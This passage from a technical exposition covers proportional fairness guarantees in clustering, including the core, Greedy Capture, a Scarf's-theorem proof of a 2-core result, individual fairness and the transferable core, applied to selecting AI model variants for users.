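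A simpler approach is to consider only the users' own positions as variants. Micha and Shah show that this at most doubles the factor of whatever algorithm the provider uses. If a coalition wants a point y, let c be the member closest to y. Every other member j then has d(j, c) ≤ d(j, y) + d(y, c) ≤ 2 · d(j, y), so no member is more than twice as far from c's position as from y.

Repeating the earlier proof for Greedy Capture gives a better bound than the 4.83 obtained by doubling 1 + √2. The ball around c covers the coalition by radius r + d(c, y), which is at most r + d(i, y). User i therefore gains at most a factor of 1 + r/d(i, y), and the furthest member gains at most a factor of 2 + 2 · d(i, y)/r. The smaller of these bounds never exceeds 3. So a provider who can build anything, but considers only the positions of actual users, can get a guarantee of 3 in any metric space with the ordinary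 algorithm.

Sampling also needs a new argument when there are infinitely many candidates, because Chen and colleagues' sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For Euclidean space with t dimensions, Micha and Shah give a sample size that grows in proportion to (k²/ε²) × (t · k · ln k + ln(1/δ)), where ε is again the margin on the quota and δ is the accepted probability of failure. This sample size depends on the number of dimensions instead of the number of candidates, so describing users' preferences in more dimensions requires data from more users.

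### Trees

On a tree where every node is available as a variant, the exact core is never empty. Micha and Shah's method for finding a selection in it is quite different from Greedy Capture. It picks any node as the root and works from the outermost nodes toward it. Whenever a node and the nodes below it contain at least a quota of remaining users, the method opens a variant at that node and removes the whole branch. If anything is left at the end, it opens the root too.

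To see why this works, suppose a coalition blocks the solution by moving to a new variant. No member's path to that variant can run through an open node, because that node would be at least as close and the member would gain nothing by moving. The coalition therefore lies in one connected piece of the tree with no open nodes. But the whole coalition, which is a full quota, is then below the top node of that piece, so the method would have opened that node when it reached it.

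The proof requires that only one path connect any two nodes. In a network with loops, a user may have a path around an open variant. Micha and Shah show that a dense enough grid can reproduce their example in the plane with a factor of 1.4, so the exact core can be empty on general networks. They leave open whether the core can be empty when every node is both an available variant and the position of a user.

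### Searching for a better selection

Because Greedy Capture can miss the exact core, Chen and colleagues also propose a local search called Local Capture. The provider sets a target α and starts from k random variants. For each unchosen variant, the search counts the users who would be more than α times closer to it than to their current variant. If the count reaches the quota, the unchosen variant replaces the chosen one that is nearest to the fewest users. The search ends when a full pass through the unchosen variants produces no swap.

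Start the ninety-user example from the k-means selection of 5, 1000 and 2000, with α = 1 and variants available at 0, 5, 10, 1000 and 2000:

- Thirty users want 0. The variants at 1000 and 2000 have fifteen users each, and 1000 makes way.
- The users at 10 want a variant there, as do those at 1000, who now depend on the variant at 5. The variant at 2000 has the fewest users and makes way.
- The users at 1000 and 2000 all want 1000. Nobody uses 5 any more, so it makes way.

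The selection is now 0, 10 and 1000, and no coalition remains.

If the local search ends, its result is in the α-core by construction. If the α-core is empty, the search swaps forever, and Chen and colleagues do not prove that it ends even when a suitable selection exists. In their experiments, they limited the number of passes and used binary search to find the smallest α for which the search finished within that limit. It makes sense to run both algorithms, because Greedy Capture always returns a selection with a known worst case, and the local search often improves on it.

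### Experiments against k-means

Chen and colleagues audited k-means as part of a comparison between their two algorithms and k-means++, a standard heuristic for k-means that spreads out its starting centres and then improves them step by step. They used Euclidean distance and treated every data point as both a user and an available variant. The iris data cover 150 flowers, fifty from each of three species. The diabetes records list features such as glucose, blood pressure and age. The network data are a sample of 100,000 records from 18 million.

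| Data | Smallest α for k-means++ | Smallest α for local search | k-means objective, local search against k-means++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1 in every run | 1 in every run | Comparable |
| Diabetes | Above 1 in some runs | Below 1.01 in every run | Clearly different, but mostly of the same order of magnitude |
| Network traffic | About 1,000 to 10,000 times that of local search | Far lower | About 1,000 to 10,000 times higher |

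Greedy Capture did about as well as the local search on the network data, with the same large advantage in proportionality and the same much higher squared loss. On the other two datasets, it sometimes returned a selection outside the exact core even though the core was not empty. On the flower data, k-means++ therefore produced more proportional results than Greedy Capture, which was designed for proportionality. A worst-case guarantee is very useful on data where a few distant points can attract most of the variants, but it adds little when the data already falls into a few natural clusters of similar size.

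The network data are of the second kind. Chen and colleagues report that three of its 23 classes of traffic make up 98.3% of the records. Under k-means, a few extreme records can each get their own variant while huge groups share. The size of the gap in α should be read with some caution, however, because ratios become enormous for records that are almost identical to a variant. Chen and colleagues also measured α using a sample of only 400 candidate variants, for speed. Sampling can miss blocking coalitions but can't create false ones, so it can only make α look smaller.

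None of the three datasets records anybody's preferences. They show that k-means and the core conflict outside constructed examples, but a provider of AI models can't use them to predict how large the conflict will be for its own users.

A provider can answer that with an audit. In *Check, Please*, He, Vollen and Elkind (2026) argue for checking the output of the usual clustering method instead of insisting on a new one. They observe that k-means and its relatives remain dominant because they are simple and fast and have long been useful, and that people who rely on these methods may not want to give them up. Checking the core takes little computation. A provider can run k-means, compute the smallest α its selection satisfies, and turn to Greedy Capture or the local search only if the result is poor.

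Offering a few more variants may remove most of the conflict. On the network data, Chen and colleagues combined the k centres from the local search with the k from k-means++, then removed centres as long as α stayed within 1.2 times its local search value and the squared loss stayed within 1.5 times its k-means++ value. For every k up to 10, they needed at most three extra centres. They kept the quota at n/k, so the extra centres didn't entitle smaller groups to make claims. In the worst case, a provider might need k extra variants.

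When the number of variants is fixed, the provider can look for the selection with the lowest total loss among those roughly in the core. For each candidate y, let R be the distance from y to its q-th nearest user, where q is the quota. If a selection is in the α-core, at least one of those q users has a selected variant no more than α times as far away as y, so that variant is within (1 + α)R of y. Chen and colleagues turn this into one linear constraint per candidate and add it to a standard linear program for k-median. The program's solution can include fractions of a variant, which they then round to whole variants.

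If some selection in the α-core has a total loss of c, Chen and colleagues' method finds one with a total loss of at most 8c, assuming that every user's position is an available variant. However, its fairness guarantee is much weaker, with a factor of 27(1 + α) + 1. Even for the exact core, where α = 1, the factor is 55, compared with 2.4142 for Greedy Capture. The method's linear program must also cover the entire dataset, and Chen and colleagues list finding a faster and more transparent method as an open problem.

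## When every user's ideal variant can be built

Greedy Capture's factor of 2.4142 holds for any list of candidate variants, even if none of them suits any user well. A stronger guarantee is possible if the provider could build a perfect variant for any one user. Every user's own point is then a candidate, which the clustering literature writes as N ⊆ C. In August 2026, Cookson and colleagues proved that in this case there is always a selection in the 2-core that also satisfies the stricter Droop version and places all its variants at users' own points.

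### What the condition asks of a provider

The condition holds if the provider can fit a model to any single user's preferences. It only has to build variants for whichever k users it picks. Training a full reward model for one person isn't feasible, but the less demanding personalisation methods that Halpern and colleagues describe might make the condition roughly true.

The condition fails if the provider chooses from a fixed catalogue, such as its existing models or a list of personas. It also fails if the provider refuses to build a user's ideal variant, such as a model with no safety rules.

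A less obvious requirement is that distances be the same in both directions. This doesn't restrict the losses when users and variants are separate things, because only users have losses. But once a variant can be at a user's own point, the variant fitted to one user must suit a second user exactly as badly as the second user's variant suits the first. Suppose one person reads English and Spanish but prefers English, and another reads only Spanish. The Spanish variant is slightly worse for the first person, while the English one is useless to the second. If each person has a perfect variant, no distance can represent both of these losses.

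### Three users on a circle

No factor below 2 can be guaranteed, even if the provider can build any variant. In one example, three users are at positions 0, 2 and 4 on a circle of circumference 6, and each user's loss is the distance along the circle to the variant. The provider offers one variant, so any two users can block it under the Droop quota. If the variant is at 0, the users at 2 and 4 each have a loss of 2, and a variant at 3 would halve both losses.

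Other positions are no better. By symmetry, we need only consider a variant at a position s between 0 and 1. The users at 2 and 4 then have losses of 2 − s and 2 + s, and a variant at 3 − s/2 would halve both losses. The α-Droop core is therefore empty for every α below 2.

In this example, most of the available points have no user. Cookson and colleagues adapt it to the case where the candidates are exactly the users' points. They place users at evenly spaced points around the circle, with 30% of the population at each of the three original positions and the other 10% spread over the rest. Any two of the large groups still form a majority, and finer spacing brings the factor arbitrarily close to 2. Placing copies of the example far apart then gives the same bound for the Hare quota. Chen and colleagues had shown only a bound of 1.5 for this case. Phuoc Lucky Trinh raised it to 2 in a 2024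 bachelor's thesis, using a more complicated example.

The new theorem and the circle together also settle the question of β-plurality points in general spaces. A point with β = 1/2 always exists if every user's point is available, and no larger β can be guaranteed.

### Spreading variants out

The proof begins by allowing fractions of variants. Each of the n users has one token, which can be split, and q is the Droop quota as a whole number of users. A fractional selection spreads up to n tokens over the candidates in any way, and q tokens on one candidate count as a whole variant.

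User i's loss in a fractional selection is Rᵢ, the radius of the smallest ball around the user that contains at least q tokens. If the selection uses fewer than q tokens in total, Rᵢ is a fixed number larger than every distance.

Each user has one token, and a group of users can object to a fractional selection if it can spread its members' tokens so that every member's radius falls. A group smaller than the quota has too few tokens to do this.

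On the circle, q is 2 and there are three tokens. If one token is at each of the midpoints 1, 3 and 5, each user has two tokens at distance 1, so every radius is 1. Two users could object only if both their tokens were less than 1 from each of them, which is impossible because the users are 2 apart. All three could object only if each had two tokens less than 1 away. No token can be that close to two users, so they would need six tokens, and there are only three. No group can therefore object, although every whole variant on this circle faces a blocking coalition in the exact Droop core.

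### Scarf's theorem

The proof that such a fractional selection always exists uses a theorem that Herbert Scarf published in 1967. The theorem concerns games in which each coalition can secure certain outcomes for its members, but members can't transfer utility to one another. The core of such a game is the set of outcomes for the whole population that no coalition can improve on for all its members.

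The theorem depends on balanced families of coalitions. A family is balanced if each coalition can meet for some fraction of a day so that every player's time adds up to exactly one day. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, calls such families "generalized partitions" and gives an example with four players. Player 1 spends a third of the day with each of the other three, and players 2, 3 and 4 spend their remaining two thirds together.

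A game is balanced if, for every balanced family of coalitions, whenever each coalition could secure certain payoffs for its members, the whole population can secure all those payoffs at once. Scarf's theorem is that every balanced game has a non-empty core.

With whole variants, the three users on the circle do not form a balanced game. Each pair could have a variant at distance 1 from both its members, and if each pair meets for half the day, every user is busy for the whole day. But no single variant is within distance 1 of all three users. Fractional selections avoid this problem. Each pair puts its two tokens at its midpoint, and adding half of each pair's selection gives one token at each midpoint, which is the fractional selection described above.

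The same construction works for any balanced family in which each coalition can use its own tokens to give every member i a radius of at most rᵢ. It multiplies each coalition's selection by the fraction of the day the coalition meets, then adds the results.

- The total is at most n tokens, because each user's token counts for one full day.
- Every coalition that includes user i puts at least q tokens within rᵢ of i. The fractions for these coalitions add up to 1, so the combined selection also has at least q tokens there. Tokens from other coalitions can't increase i's radius.

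The whole population can therefore give every user i a radius of at most rᵢ at the same time. The game is thus balanced, so by Scarf's theorem there is a fractional selection that no group can object to.

### Back to whole variants

Take this fractional selection, and if any tokens are unspent, put them anywhere. Let Bᵢ be the ball of radius Rᵢ around user i. The provider then chooses whole variants as follows:

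1. Sort the users by Rᵢ, from smallest to largest.
2. Go through them in order. Keep a user if their ball shares no candidate with the ball of any user kept so far.
3. Open a variant at the point of each user kept.

Every kept ball contains at least q tokens, and no two kept balls share a token. Since q(k + 1) is greater than n, there are at most k kept users.

A user i who isn't kept has a ball that overlaps the ball of some kept user j, who came earlier in the order. Let c be a candidate in both balls. By the triangle inequality,

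d(i, j) ≤ d(i, c) + d(c, j) ≤ Rᵢ + Rⱼ ≤ 2Rᵢ.

The last step holds because j came first, so Rⱼ is no larger than Rᵢ. Every user's loss is therefore at most 2Rᵢ.

Suppose a coalition of at least q users could block with a variant y at α = 2. Each member i would have 2 · d(i, y) < ℓᵢ(X) ≤ 2Rᵢ, so d(i, y) < Rᵢ. The members could then put q of their tokens on y, and each member's radius would fall to d(i, y). But no group can object to the fractional selection, so no such coalition exists.

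On the circle, all three radii are 1. If the provider starts with the user at 0, whose ball touches the other two at 1 and 5, the only variant opens at 0. The users at 2 and 4 then have a loss of 2, which is twice their radius. A variant at 3 would halve that loss, but no variant would reduce it further for both users, so they can't block at α = 2.

The version above needs a finite list of candidates. Cookson and colleagues extend it to an infinite list by contradiction. There are only finitely many ways to choose up to k users. If every choice had a blocking coalition, we could take one blocking variant for each choice and add the users' own points. The theorem would then fail on this finite list.

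The provider needs the condition N ⊆ C only to open variants at users' exact points. With a fixed catalogue, the provider could instead open the candidate nearest to each kept user j, which is at most Rⱼ away. Other users' losses would then be at most 3Rᵢ, giving a factor of 3, which is worse than Greedy Capture's. If the provider fits models and each is within e of its user's point, losses are at most 2Rᵢ + e. Any group that meets the quota then has a member whose loss is at most e more than twice their distance to the proposed variant.

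### How a language model found the proof

GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, produced the theorem's entire proof, including the supporting lemmas. Cookson and colleagues first gave it the general problem, which it couldn't solve even after many rounds of thinking. They then asked about the case of a single variant, and the model found a simple proof that sets up a linear program and rounds its optimal solution to one variant.

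Cookson and colleagues then returned to the general problem. They gave the model its own proof for one variant and suggested a similar strategy of finding an object that resembles the exact core and rounding it to a selection in the 2-Droop core. This time, the model used Scarf's theorem to find the fractional selection. Cookson and colleagues checked the proof and rewrote much of it for clarity, but kept its main arguments.

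People therefore supplied much of the strategy. Kellerhals and Peters had already asked whether one could start with the case of a single variant and then extend the method to larger k. *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages* (2023) mentions several earlier methods that handle complex matching markets by rounding a fractional solution from Scarf's work. The model's contribution seems to have been a fractional loss that makes the game balanced and adds only a factor of 2 when the solution is rounded.

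### Why the proof isn't an algorithm

Given the right fractional selection over a finite list, the provider can round it in polynomial time, but finding that selection is difficult. Scarf's proof contains a procedure that follows a path from a known starting point to a solution. The path must end, but it can be extremely long.

*Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues, 2009) describes the underlying problem, called End of the Line. It concerns a network of one-way links in which each node has at most one link in and one link out. Given one node where a path begins, the task is to find another node where a path begins or ends. One must exist, since a path in a finite network can't go on forever. But the network may have exponentially many nodes, and we can only look up the neighbours of one node at a time.

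Problems that reduce to this one form the class PPAD. Kintali and colleagues proved that finding a core point of a balanced game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for computing Nash equilibria, which researchers think is unlikely to exist.

Martínez Mori and Toriello (2025) conclude in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* that Scarf's theorem is an existence result for all practical purposes, partly because the known proofs take limits. This reason carries less weight for clustering with a finite list of candidates, because each radius can take only finitely many values. Van der Heyden explains in *A Path Following Procedure for Finding a Point in the Core* that Scarf's procedure finds a core point directly if every coalition has finitely many alternatives. The number of coalitions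 is still a serious obstacle, since ninety users can form about 10²⁷ of them.

None of this proves that the clustering problem is hard, because the PPAD result covers balanced games in general and clustering games have much more structure. Stable marriage also has special structure, and for that problem *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages* gives what it describes as the first polynomial-time convergence result for Scarf's algorithm. Selections are also easier to check in clustering. A provider with a finite list of candidates can check one by counting users, whereas in the games of Martínez Mori and Toriello, checking whether an outcome is in the core is co-NP-complete.

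### What a provider can compute today

When k is small, the provider can try every set of k users instead of using Scarf's theorem to find one. The theorem still guarantees that at least one set passes the audit at α = 2. With 200 users and three variants, there are 1,313,400 sets. If the candidates are the users' own points, auditing them all takes a manageable fifty billion steps or so. The search also finds the set with the smallest α for those users, and that α may be far below 2. The method soon becomes impractical as k grows, since seven variants already give more than two trillion sets.

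The local search of Chen and colleagues never ends if the α-core is empty. The theorem guarantees that a solution exists at α = 2 when every user's point is a candidate, but the search may still fail to find one.

For larger problems, there is a gap between what exists and what a fast algorithm can guarantee:

| Variants the provider can offer | Some selection always achieves | No smaller factor is always possible than | Guarantee from a polynomial-time algorithm |
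|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed catalogue | 2.4142 | 2.1508 | 2.4142 |
| A finite catalogue that includes every user's point | 2 | 2 | 2.4142 |
| Any point of a general metric space | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Any point of a Euclidean space | 2 | 1.155 | 2 + ε |

Running Greedy Capture on the users' own points gives the guarantee of 3. In the Euclidean case, the method of Micha and Shah already gets arbitrarily close to 2. The new theorem shows that the users' own points are enough to reach 2, even under the Droop quota. A provider that represents preferences as points in Euclidean space and can build a variant anywhere in it therefore gets almost as good a guarantee from the fast algorithm. The difference in guarantees matters more when the provider has a finite list of variants or measures distance in another way.

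## Guarantees for single users and for a group's average loss

A selection in the core can still leave one user with a very high loss, or a large group with a high total loss, because users have a claim only if they form a full quota and would all gain. Individual fairness gives each user a claim of their own. The transferable core gives a claim to any large enough group whose total loss would fall, even if some members gain nothing.

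### A variant in each user's neighbourhood

With k facilities for n people, each facility serves n/k people on average. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, suggest that a person might therefore reasonably hope for a facility no further away than the furthest of their nearest n/k people, counting themselves. This distance is shorter where people live closer together, so a hospital within a mile is a fair expectation in a city but not in the countryside.

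Let r(i) be the radius of the smallest ball around user i that contains at least n/k users. A selection X is β-individually fair if

ℓᵢ(X) ≤ β · r(i) for every user i.

In the ninety-user example, the users at 0 and at 10 have a radius of 0, because thirty users share each point. The k-means selection of 5, 1000 and 2000 therefore fails for every β. The users at 2000 have a radius of 1000, because they have to look that far to find thirty people. The selection of 0, 10 and 1000 is exactly fair to them.

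Individual fairness needs the condition N ⊆ C because the radius depends only on where the users are. If thirty users share a point and the nearest candidate variant is 100 away, their radius is 0, so no selection is individually fair for any β. The core doesn't have this problem, since a group can only ask for a variant that exists.

A fast algorithm always achieves β = 2. It opens a variant at the point of the user s with the smallest radius, removes every user i whose distance from s is at most r(i) + r(s), and repeats this with the remaining users. The balls around the chosen users don't overlap and each contains at least n/k users, so the algorithm opens at most k variants. Each removed user i has a radius of at least r(s), so their loss is at most 2 · r(i). Cookson and colleagues use nearly the same procedure to round a fractional selection to whole variants. Here each user's token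 stays at that user's own point, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for the fractional selection.

Bajpai, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Priority k-Center* that Ján Plesník published this algorithm in 1987 for a more general problem, in which each user can have any distance limit. They also give a method for a fixed catalogue, which finds a selection that keeps every user within three times their limit, provided that some selection from the catalogue meets every limit. A provider could use this method when N ⊆ C does not hold, but would have to set limits that its catalogue can meet.

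Jung and colleagues show that no factor below 2 can always be guaranteed. In one example, twelve users are at the corners of three distant squares with sides of length 1, distance is measured along the sides, and k = 4. Each user has two neighbours at distance 1, so every radius is 1. At least one square gets no more than one variant, so one of its corners is at least 2 from the nearest variant. With straight-line distance, the same example gives a factor of √2. On a line, exact fairness is always possible because each user's n/k nearest users are consecutive, so placing a variant at every (n/k)-th user puts one among them.

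Some providers face a price for each variant instead of a fixed k. *Individually Fair Facility Location* (Dabas, Khuller and Maiti, 2026) gives an algorithm for this case that keeps every user within three times their limit. The variants' prices and the users' losses add up to at most 1.725 times the lowest total possible when no user exceeds their limit. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below three for every user and also keep the total within a constant factor of that minimum. In the paper's experiments on real data, over 99.8% of users stayed within their original limit, so the worst case seems rare.

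### Adding up a group's losses

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering*, let a group object on the basis of its total loss. For γ and α of at least 1, a selection X is in the (γ, α)-transferable core if there is no group S of at least γ · n/k users and no variant y with

α · Σ d(i, y) < Σ ℓᵢ(X), where both sums run over the users i in S.

The number γ raises the group size needed for a claim, and α raises the gain needed. (Li and colleagues call this simply the core and use the letters differently. The name used here comes from Kellerhals and Peters.)

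In game theory, utility is transferable if the members of a group who gain can pay compensation to those who don't. Users of an AI model can rarely do this, so it makes more sense to read the condition as a limit on a group's average loss. Under this condition, unlike under the core, a group can object when nearly all its members would gain a great deal and one would gain nothing. However, everyone's dissatisfaction must be measured in the same unit, and a user who overstates every distance tenfold counts ten times as much.

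Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between the core and the transferable core with eleven parks for a city of 10,000 people and ten distant suburbs of 100 people each. The core requires ten parks in the city and allows the last one in any suburb. The transferable core requires the last park to go where the suburbs' total distance to it is lowest.

### Ten users on a graph

Kellerhals and Peters separate the three guarantees with an example of ten users. Users 1 to 4 share a point. The other six form a grid, with 5, 6 and 7 above 8, 9 and 10, and edges of length 1 join neighbours. An edge of length 10 connects the shared point to user 5. Distance is the length of the shortest path, and variants are available only at the users' points. With k = 4, n/k is 2.5, so a group needs at least three users.

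| | Users 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius r(i) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss under {1, 2, 6, 7} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to 9 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss under {1, 6, 8, 10} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The selection {1, 2, 6, 7} is in the exact core because a variant at 9 would help only users 8 and 9, one at 5 would help only users 5 and 8, and any other would help at most one user. But the selection isn't exactly individually fair, because user 8 has two neighbours at distance 1 and a loss of 2. It also isn't in the exact transferable core, because users 8, 9 and 10 could reduce their total loss from 4 to 2 by switching to a variant at 9. User 10 gains nothing from this switch, so the three can't block the selection in the ordinary core.

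The selection opens two variants at the point that users 1 to 4 share, so one of them is redundant. Moving it to the grid allows the selection {1, 6, 8, 10}, which satisfies all three guarantees exactly.

### From groups to single users and back

User 8's loss is twice the radius, and no selection in the exact core can do worse than that when N ⊆ C. Kellerhals and Peters prove that every selection in the α-core is (1 + α)-individually fair. Take any user j and the users within r(j) of j, who meet the quota. They could propose a variant at j's own point. Since they can't block, at least one of them, i, would gain by a factor of at most α, so ℓᵢ(X) ≤ α · d(i, j). Going from j to i and on to i's variant gives

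ℓⱼ(X) ≤ d(i, j) + ℓᵢ(X) ≤ (1 + α) · d(i, j) ≤ (1 + α) · r(j).

Conversely, every β-individually fair selection is in the 2β-core. Let S be a group that meets the quota and wants a variant y, and let f be the member furthest from y. By the triangle inequality, every other member is within 2 · d(f, y) of f. So r(f) is at most 2 · d(f, y), and f's current loss is at most 2β · d(f, y). Switching to y would reduce f's loss by a factor of at most 2β, so the group can't block. If the candidates are exactly the users' points, the factor improves to 1 + β, because y then also has a radius, which is at most d(f, y). All three bounds are tight.

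A direct proof for a particular algorithm can give a stronger guarantee than these conversions. Greedy Capture's factor of 1 + √2 converts to 3.41-individual fairness, but its selections are 2-individually fair. When the radius reaches r(j), the ball around j's point contains a quota of users, so an open variant must already have reached one of them. That user is within r(j) of both j and the variant, so the variant is within 2r(j) of j. The theorem of Cookson and colleagues guarantees groups a factor of 2, which is better than Greedy Capture's 1 + √2 but converts only to 3-individual fairness.

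The conversions also let a provider use methods designed for individual fairness to find selections near the core with a low total loss. Dabas and colleagues cite a method by Ali Vakilian and Mustafa Yalçıner that keeps users within three times their limits, with a total loss at most about 7.1 times the minimum for selections that respect the limits. If the candidates are the users' own points, the provider can set each limit at 2 · r(i), which every selection in the exact core respects. The method's selection is then 6-individually fair and therefore in the 7-core, and its total loss is at most about 7.1 times the lowest total loss in the exact core. The linear program of Chen and colleagues guarantees only a selection in the 55-core with at most 8 times that lowest loss.

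### Why a group must exceed the quota

No similar conversion works for the transferable core if a group of exactly n/k users can object. Suppose the quota is 30, with 29 users at y and a thirtieth at distance 1 from them, at the same point as the only nearby variant. The thirtieth user would be worse off with a variant at y, so the selection can be in the exact core. But switching to y would reduce the group's total loss from 29 to 1, and this ratio grows without limit as the quota increases. If an objecting group needed 60 users and the other 30 were also at the existing variant, switching to y would raise the total from 29 to 31.

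A better selection doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues place k users at each of the points 1, 2, …, k + 1 on a line, so the quota is k + 1. With only k variants, some point has no variant within a distance of ½. The k users there and one user from a neighbouring point have a total loss of at least k/2, which a variant at that point would reduce to 1. With k = 100, there are 10,100 users, and the group's total loss would fall by a factor of at least 50.

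For any γ above 1, Kellerhals and Peters prove that a selection in the α-core is in the transferable core with a gain factor of

γ(α + 1)/(γ − 1).

Let q be the quota in whole users. Let D be the q-th smallest distance from y among the group's members, and let T be the sum of all the members' distances from y.

1. Among the q members closest to y, at least one would gain by a factor of at most α. Set this member aside, add the next closest, and repeat until q − 1 members remain. The members set aside have a total loss of at most αT.
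2. Each remaining member can reach the variant of the first member set aside by way of y. Their loss is therefore at most their own distance from y plus (1 + α)D.
3. All but q − 1 members are at least D from y, so D can't be large compared with T. If the group has at least γ quotas, the extra terms (1 + α)D add up to at most (1 + α)T/(γ − 1).

The total is at most αT + T + (1 + α)T/(γ − 1), which simplifies to the bound. For a selection in the exact core and groups of two quotas, the factor is 4, and Kellerhals and Peters give examples where it comes close to 3. Greedy Capture's selections may lie outside the exact core, but it has a better bound of 2γ/(γ − 1), which is also 4 for groups of two quotas.

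### Larger coalitions instead of larger gains

A provider could also keep α at 1, so that any fall in the total counts, and raise only γ. Li and colleagues show that when users lie on a line, γ = 2 is enough and no smaller value always works. Suppose the provider places a variant at every (n/k)-th user, and a group of two quotas wants a variant y in the gap between two neighbouring variants. Fewer than n/k members are inside the gap, and each gains at most the distance from y to the nearest variant. More than n/k are outside it, and each loses at least that distance, so the total can't fall. The value γ = 2 is also enough on trees. For γ between 1 and 2, the provider can relax both conditions, with α = 1/(γ − 1).

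In general spaces, raising only the group size required for an objection does almost nothing. Take 2k users who are all at distance 1 from one another, with variants available at their own points. Any selection leaves k users with a loss of 1, and together they make up k/2 quotas. If they all move to one member's point, only that member gains, but this still lowers the group's total loss from k to k − 1. So γ must be more than k/2. Setting γ = k always works, but then only the whole population can object. The gain in this example is tiny, so also requiring a modest gain removes the objection.

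The result is very different if every member of the group must gain, as in the ordinary core. Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*, prove that multiplying the required group size by 32 is always enough, even if groups can propose several variants at once. Their proof uses only each user's ranking of the possible selections, so it doesn't need distances or the triangle inequality. But with fewer than 32 variants, the required group would be larger than the population. For users who rank single variants instead of whole selections, Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, credit Jiang and colleagues with a factor of 16, which later work reduced to 9.82 and then 5.03.

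Song and colleagues do better for small k when a group proposes one variant. For any p between 0 and 1, they prove that there are k variants such that no other variant is better than all of them for more than a fraction p + (1 − p)ᵏ of users. With 1,000 users and five variants, the best choice of p ensures that at most 465 users prefer the same other variant to all five, compared with a Hare quota of 200. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) contains the conjecture that a fraction of 2/(k + 1) is always achievable, which would reduce the limit to 333. Song and colleagues show that no smaller fraction can be guaranteed for every set of rankings.

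Li and colleagues also tested their guarantees on the locations of 6,014 people in the Finnish city of Joensuu. They ran Greedy Capture, divided the k centres among its clusters in proportion to population, and then used k-means within each cluster. With ten centres, a minimum group size of 1.49 quotas ruled out every objection, compared with 1.65 for ordinary k-means++. The improvement was modest, and the k-means objective, where lower is better, was 1.42 times as high as with k-means++.

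### A user with unusual tastes

The core gives no direct guarantee to a user whose tastes few others share. Individual fairness limits this user's loss, but the limit grows the farther the user is from others. If the fifteen users at 2000 were at 1,000,000 instead, their radius would be 999,000, and the selection 0, 10 and 1000 would still be exactly fair to them. Jung and colleagues defend longer distances in the countryside partly by noting that people in dense cities are less likely to have a car. People with unusual tastes have no obvious advantage of this kind to make up for a larger loss.

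In the transferable core, an isolated user's large loss counts in full, but the user still needs a group to object with. If everyone else in the group shares a point that already has a variant, moving a proposed variant toward the isolated user increases every other member's loss by as much as it reduces that user's. A higher γ makes this worse because the user needs more people to join them.

A larger k helps these users more directly. With six variants for the ninety users, the quota is fifteen and the radius at 2000 is 0, so individual fairness requires a variant at that point for every β.

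## Groups large enough to deserve several variants

The guarantees so far depend only on the distance from each user to the nearest variant. Once one variant suits a group, its members have no claim to a second, however large the group is. Suppose sixty of the ninety users have such similar tastes that they are all at the point 0, while fifteen users are at 1000 and fifteen at 2000. The provider can choose three of the four variants at 0, 1, 1000 and 2000. If it selects 0, 1000 and 2000, every user has a loss of zero, so the selection is in the exact core. But two thirds of the users have only one of the three variants. Allocating variants in proportion to group size would give them two, at 0 and 1, and leave one for the other thirty users.

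### For and against a second near-copy

If each user needs only the nearest variant, allocating variants in proportion to group size does harm here. Nobody would use the variant at 1, and the provider would have to drop another, such as the one at 2000, which would raise the loss of the fifteen users there from zero to 1000. Kellerhals and Peters note that such a rule can force a provider to choose several variants that are nobody's first choice. For ordinary clustering, they consider a weaker condition more sensible.

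A second variant helps a little more if the sixty users differ slightly. Suppose twenty users are at each of 0, 1 and 2, and the only variant is at 1. Adding a variant at 0 would reduce the loss of the twenty users there from 1 to 0. That reduction is still tiny next to 1000, and the core doesn't require the second variant because twenty users are fewer than the quota of thirty.

The case for the second variant is much stronger when the chosen options act together. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 10,000 people at 0, 1,000 people at 1 and eleven centres to choose. Placing one centre at 0 and ten at 1 gives everyone a loss of zero, so it satisfies both the core and the transferable core. But if the centres are delegates who vote, one eleventh of the population controls ten of the eleven votes. Aziz and colleagues want the large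 group to have ten centres and the small group one.

Model variants can also be used together. A provider might show users a slate of answers, let several reward models vote on a response, or combine several answers into one. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the last of these with the answers of k simulated people. If the variants at 0, 1000 and 2000 vote, the two that together represent a third of the users can outvote the one that represents the rest.

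### Approval within a radius

Aziz and colleagues formalize sharing in proportion to group size as a condition called proportionally representative fairness. Kellerhals and Peters show that it is equivalent to applying proportional justified representation, a condition from committee elections, at every distance. They call this version mPJR, where the m stands for metric.

For any radius r, say that a user approves every candidate within distance r. A selection X satisfies mPJR if the following holds for every r and every whole number ℓ from 1 to k:

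If at least ℓ · n/k users all approve the same ℓ candidates, X contains at least ℓ variants that are each approved by at least one of those users.

At radius 1, all sixty users approve the variants at 0 and 1. They make up two quotas, so X must contain two variants within 1 of them. The selection 0, 1 and 1000 meets this requirement, but 0, 1000 and 2000 doesn't because it has only one variant that close. A more scattered group would agree on two variants only at a larger radius, so the two it is guaranteed could be further away.

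If the provider can build any variant, Aziz and colleagues use a simpler condition: a group of ℓ quotas whose members are at most y apart gets ℓ variants within y of some member. This condition doesn't work for a fixed catalogue. Suppose all users are at 0 and the nearest available variants are at −1 and 1. The users are 0 apart and no variant is within 0 of them, so the condition can't be met. If the group could demand only as many variants as exist within that distance, it could demand none, and the provider could choose a variant at 1000. Measuring the distance from users to available variants avoids this problem.

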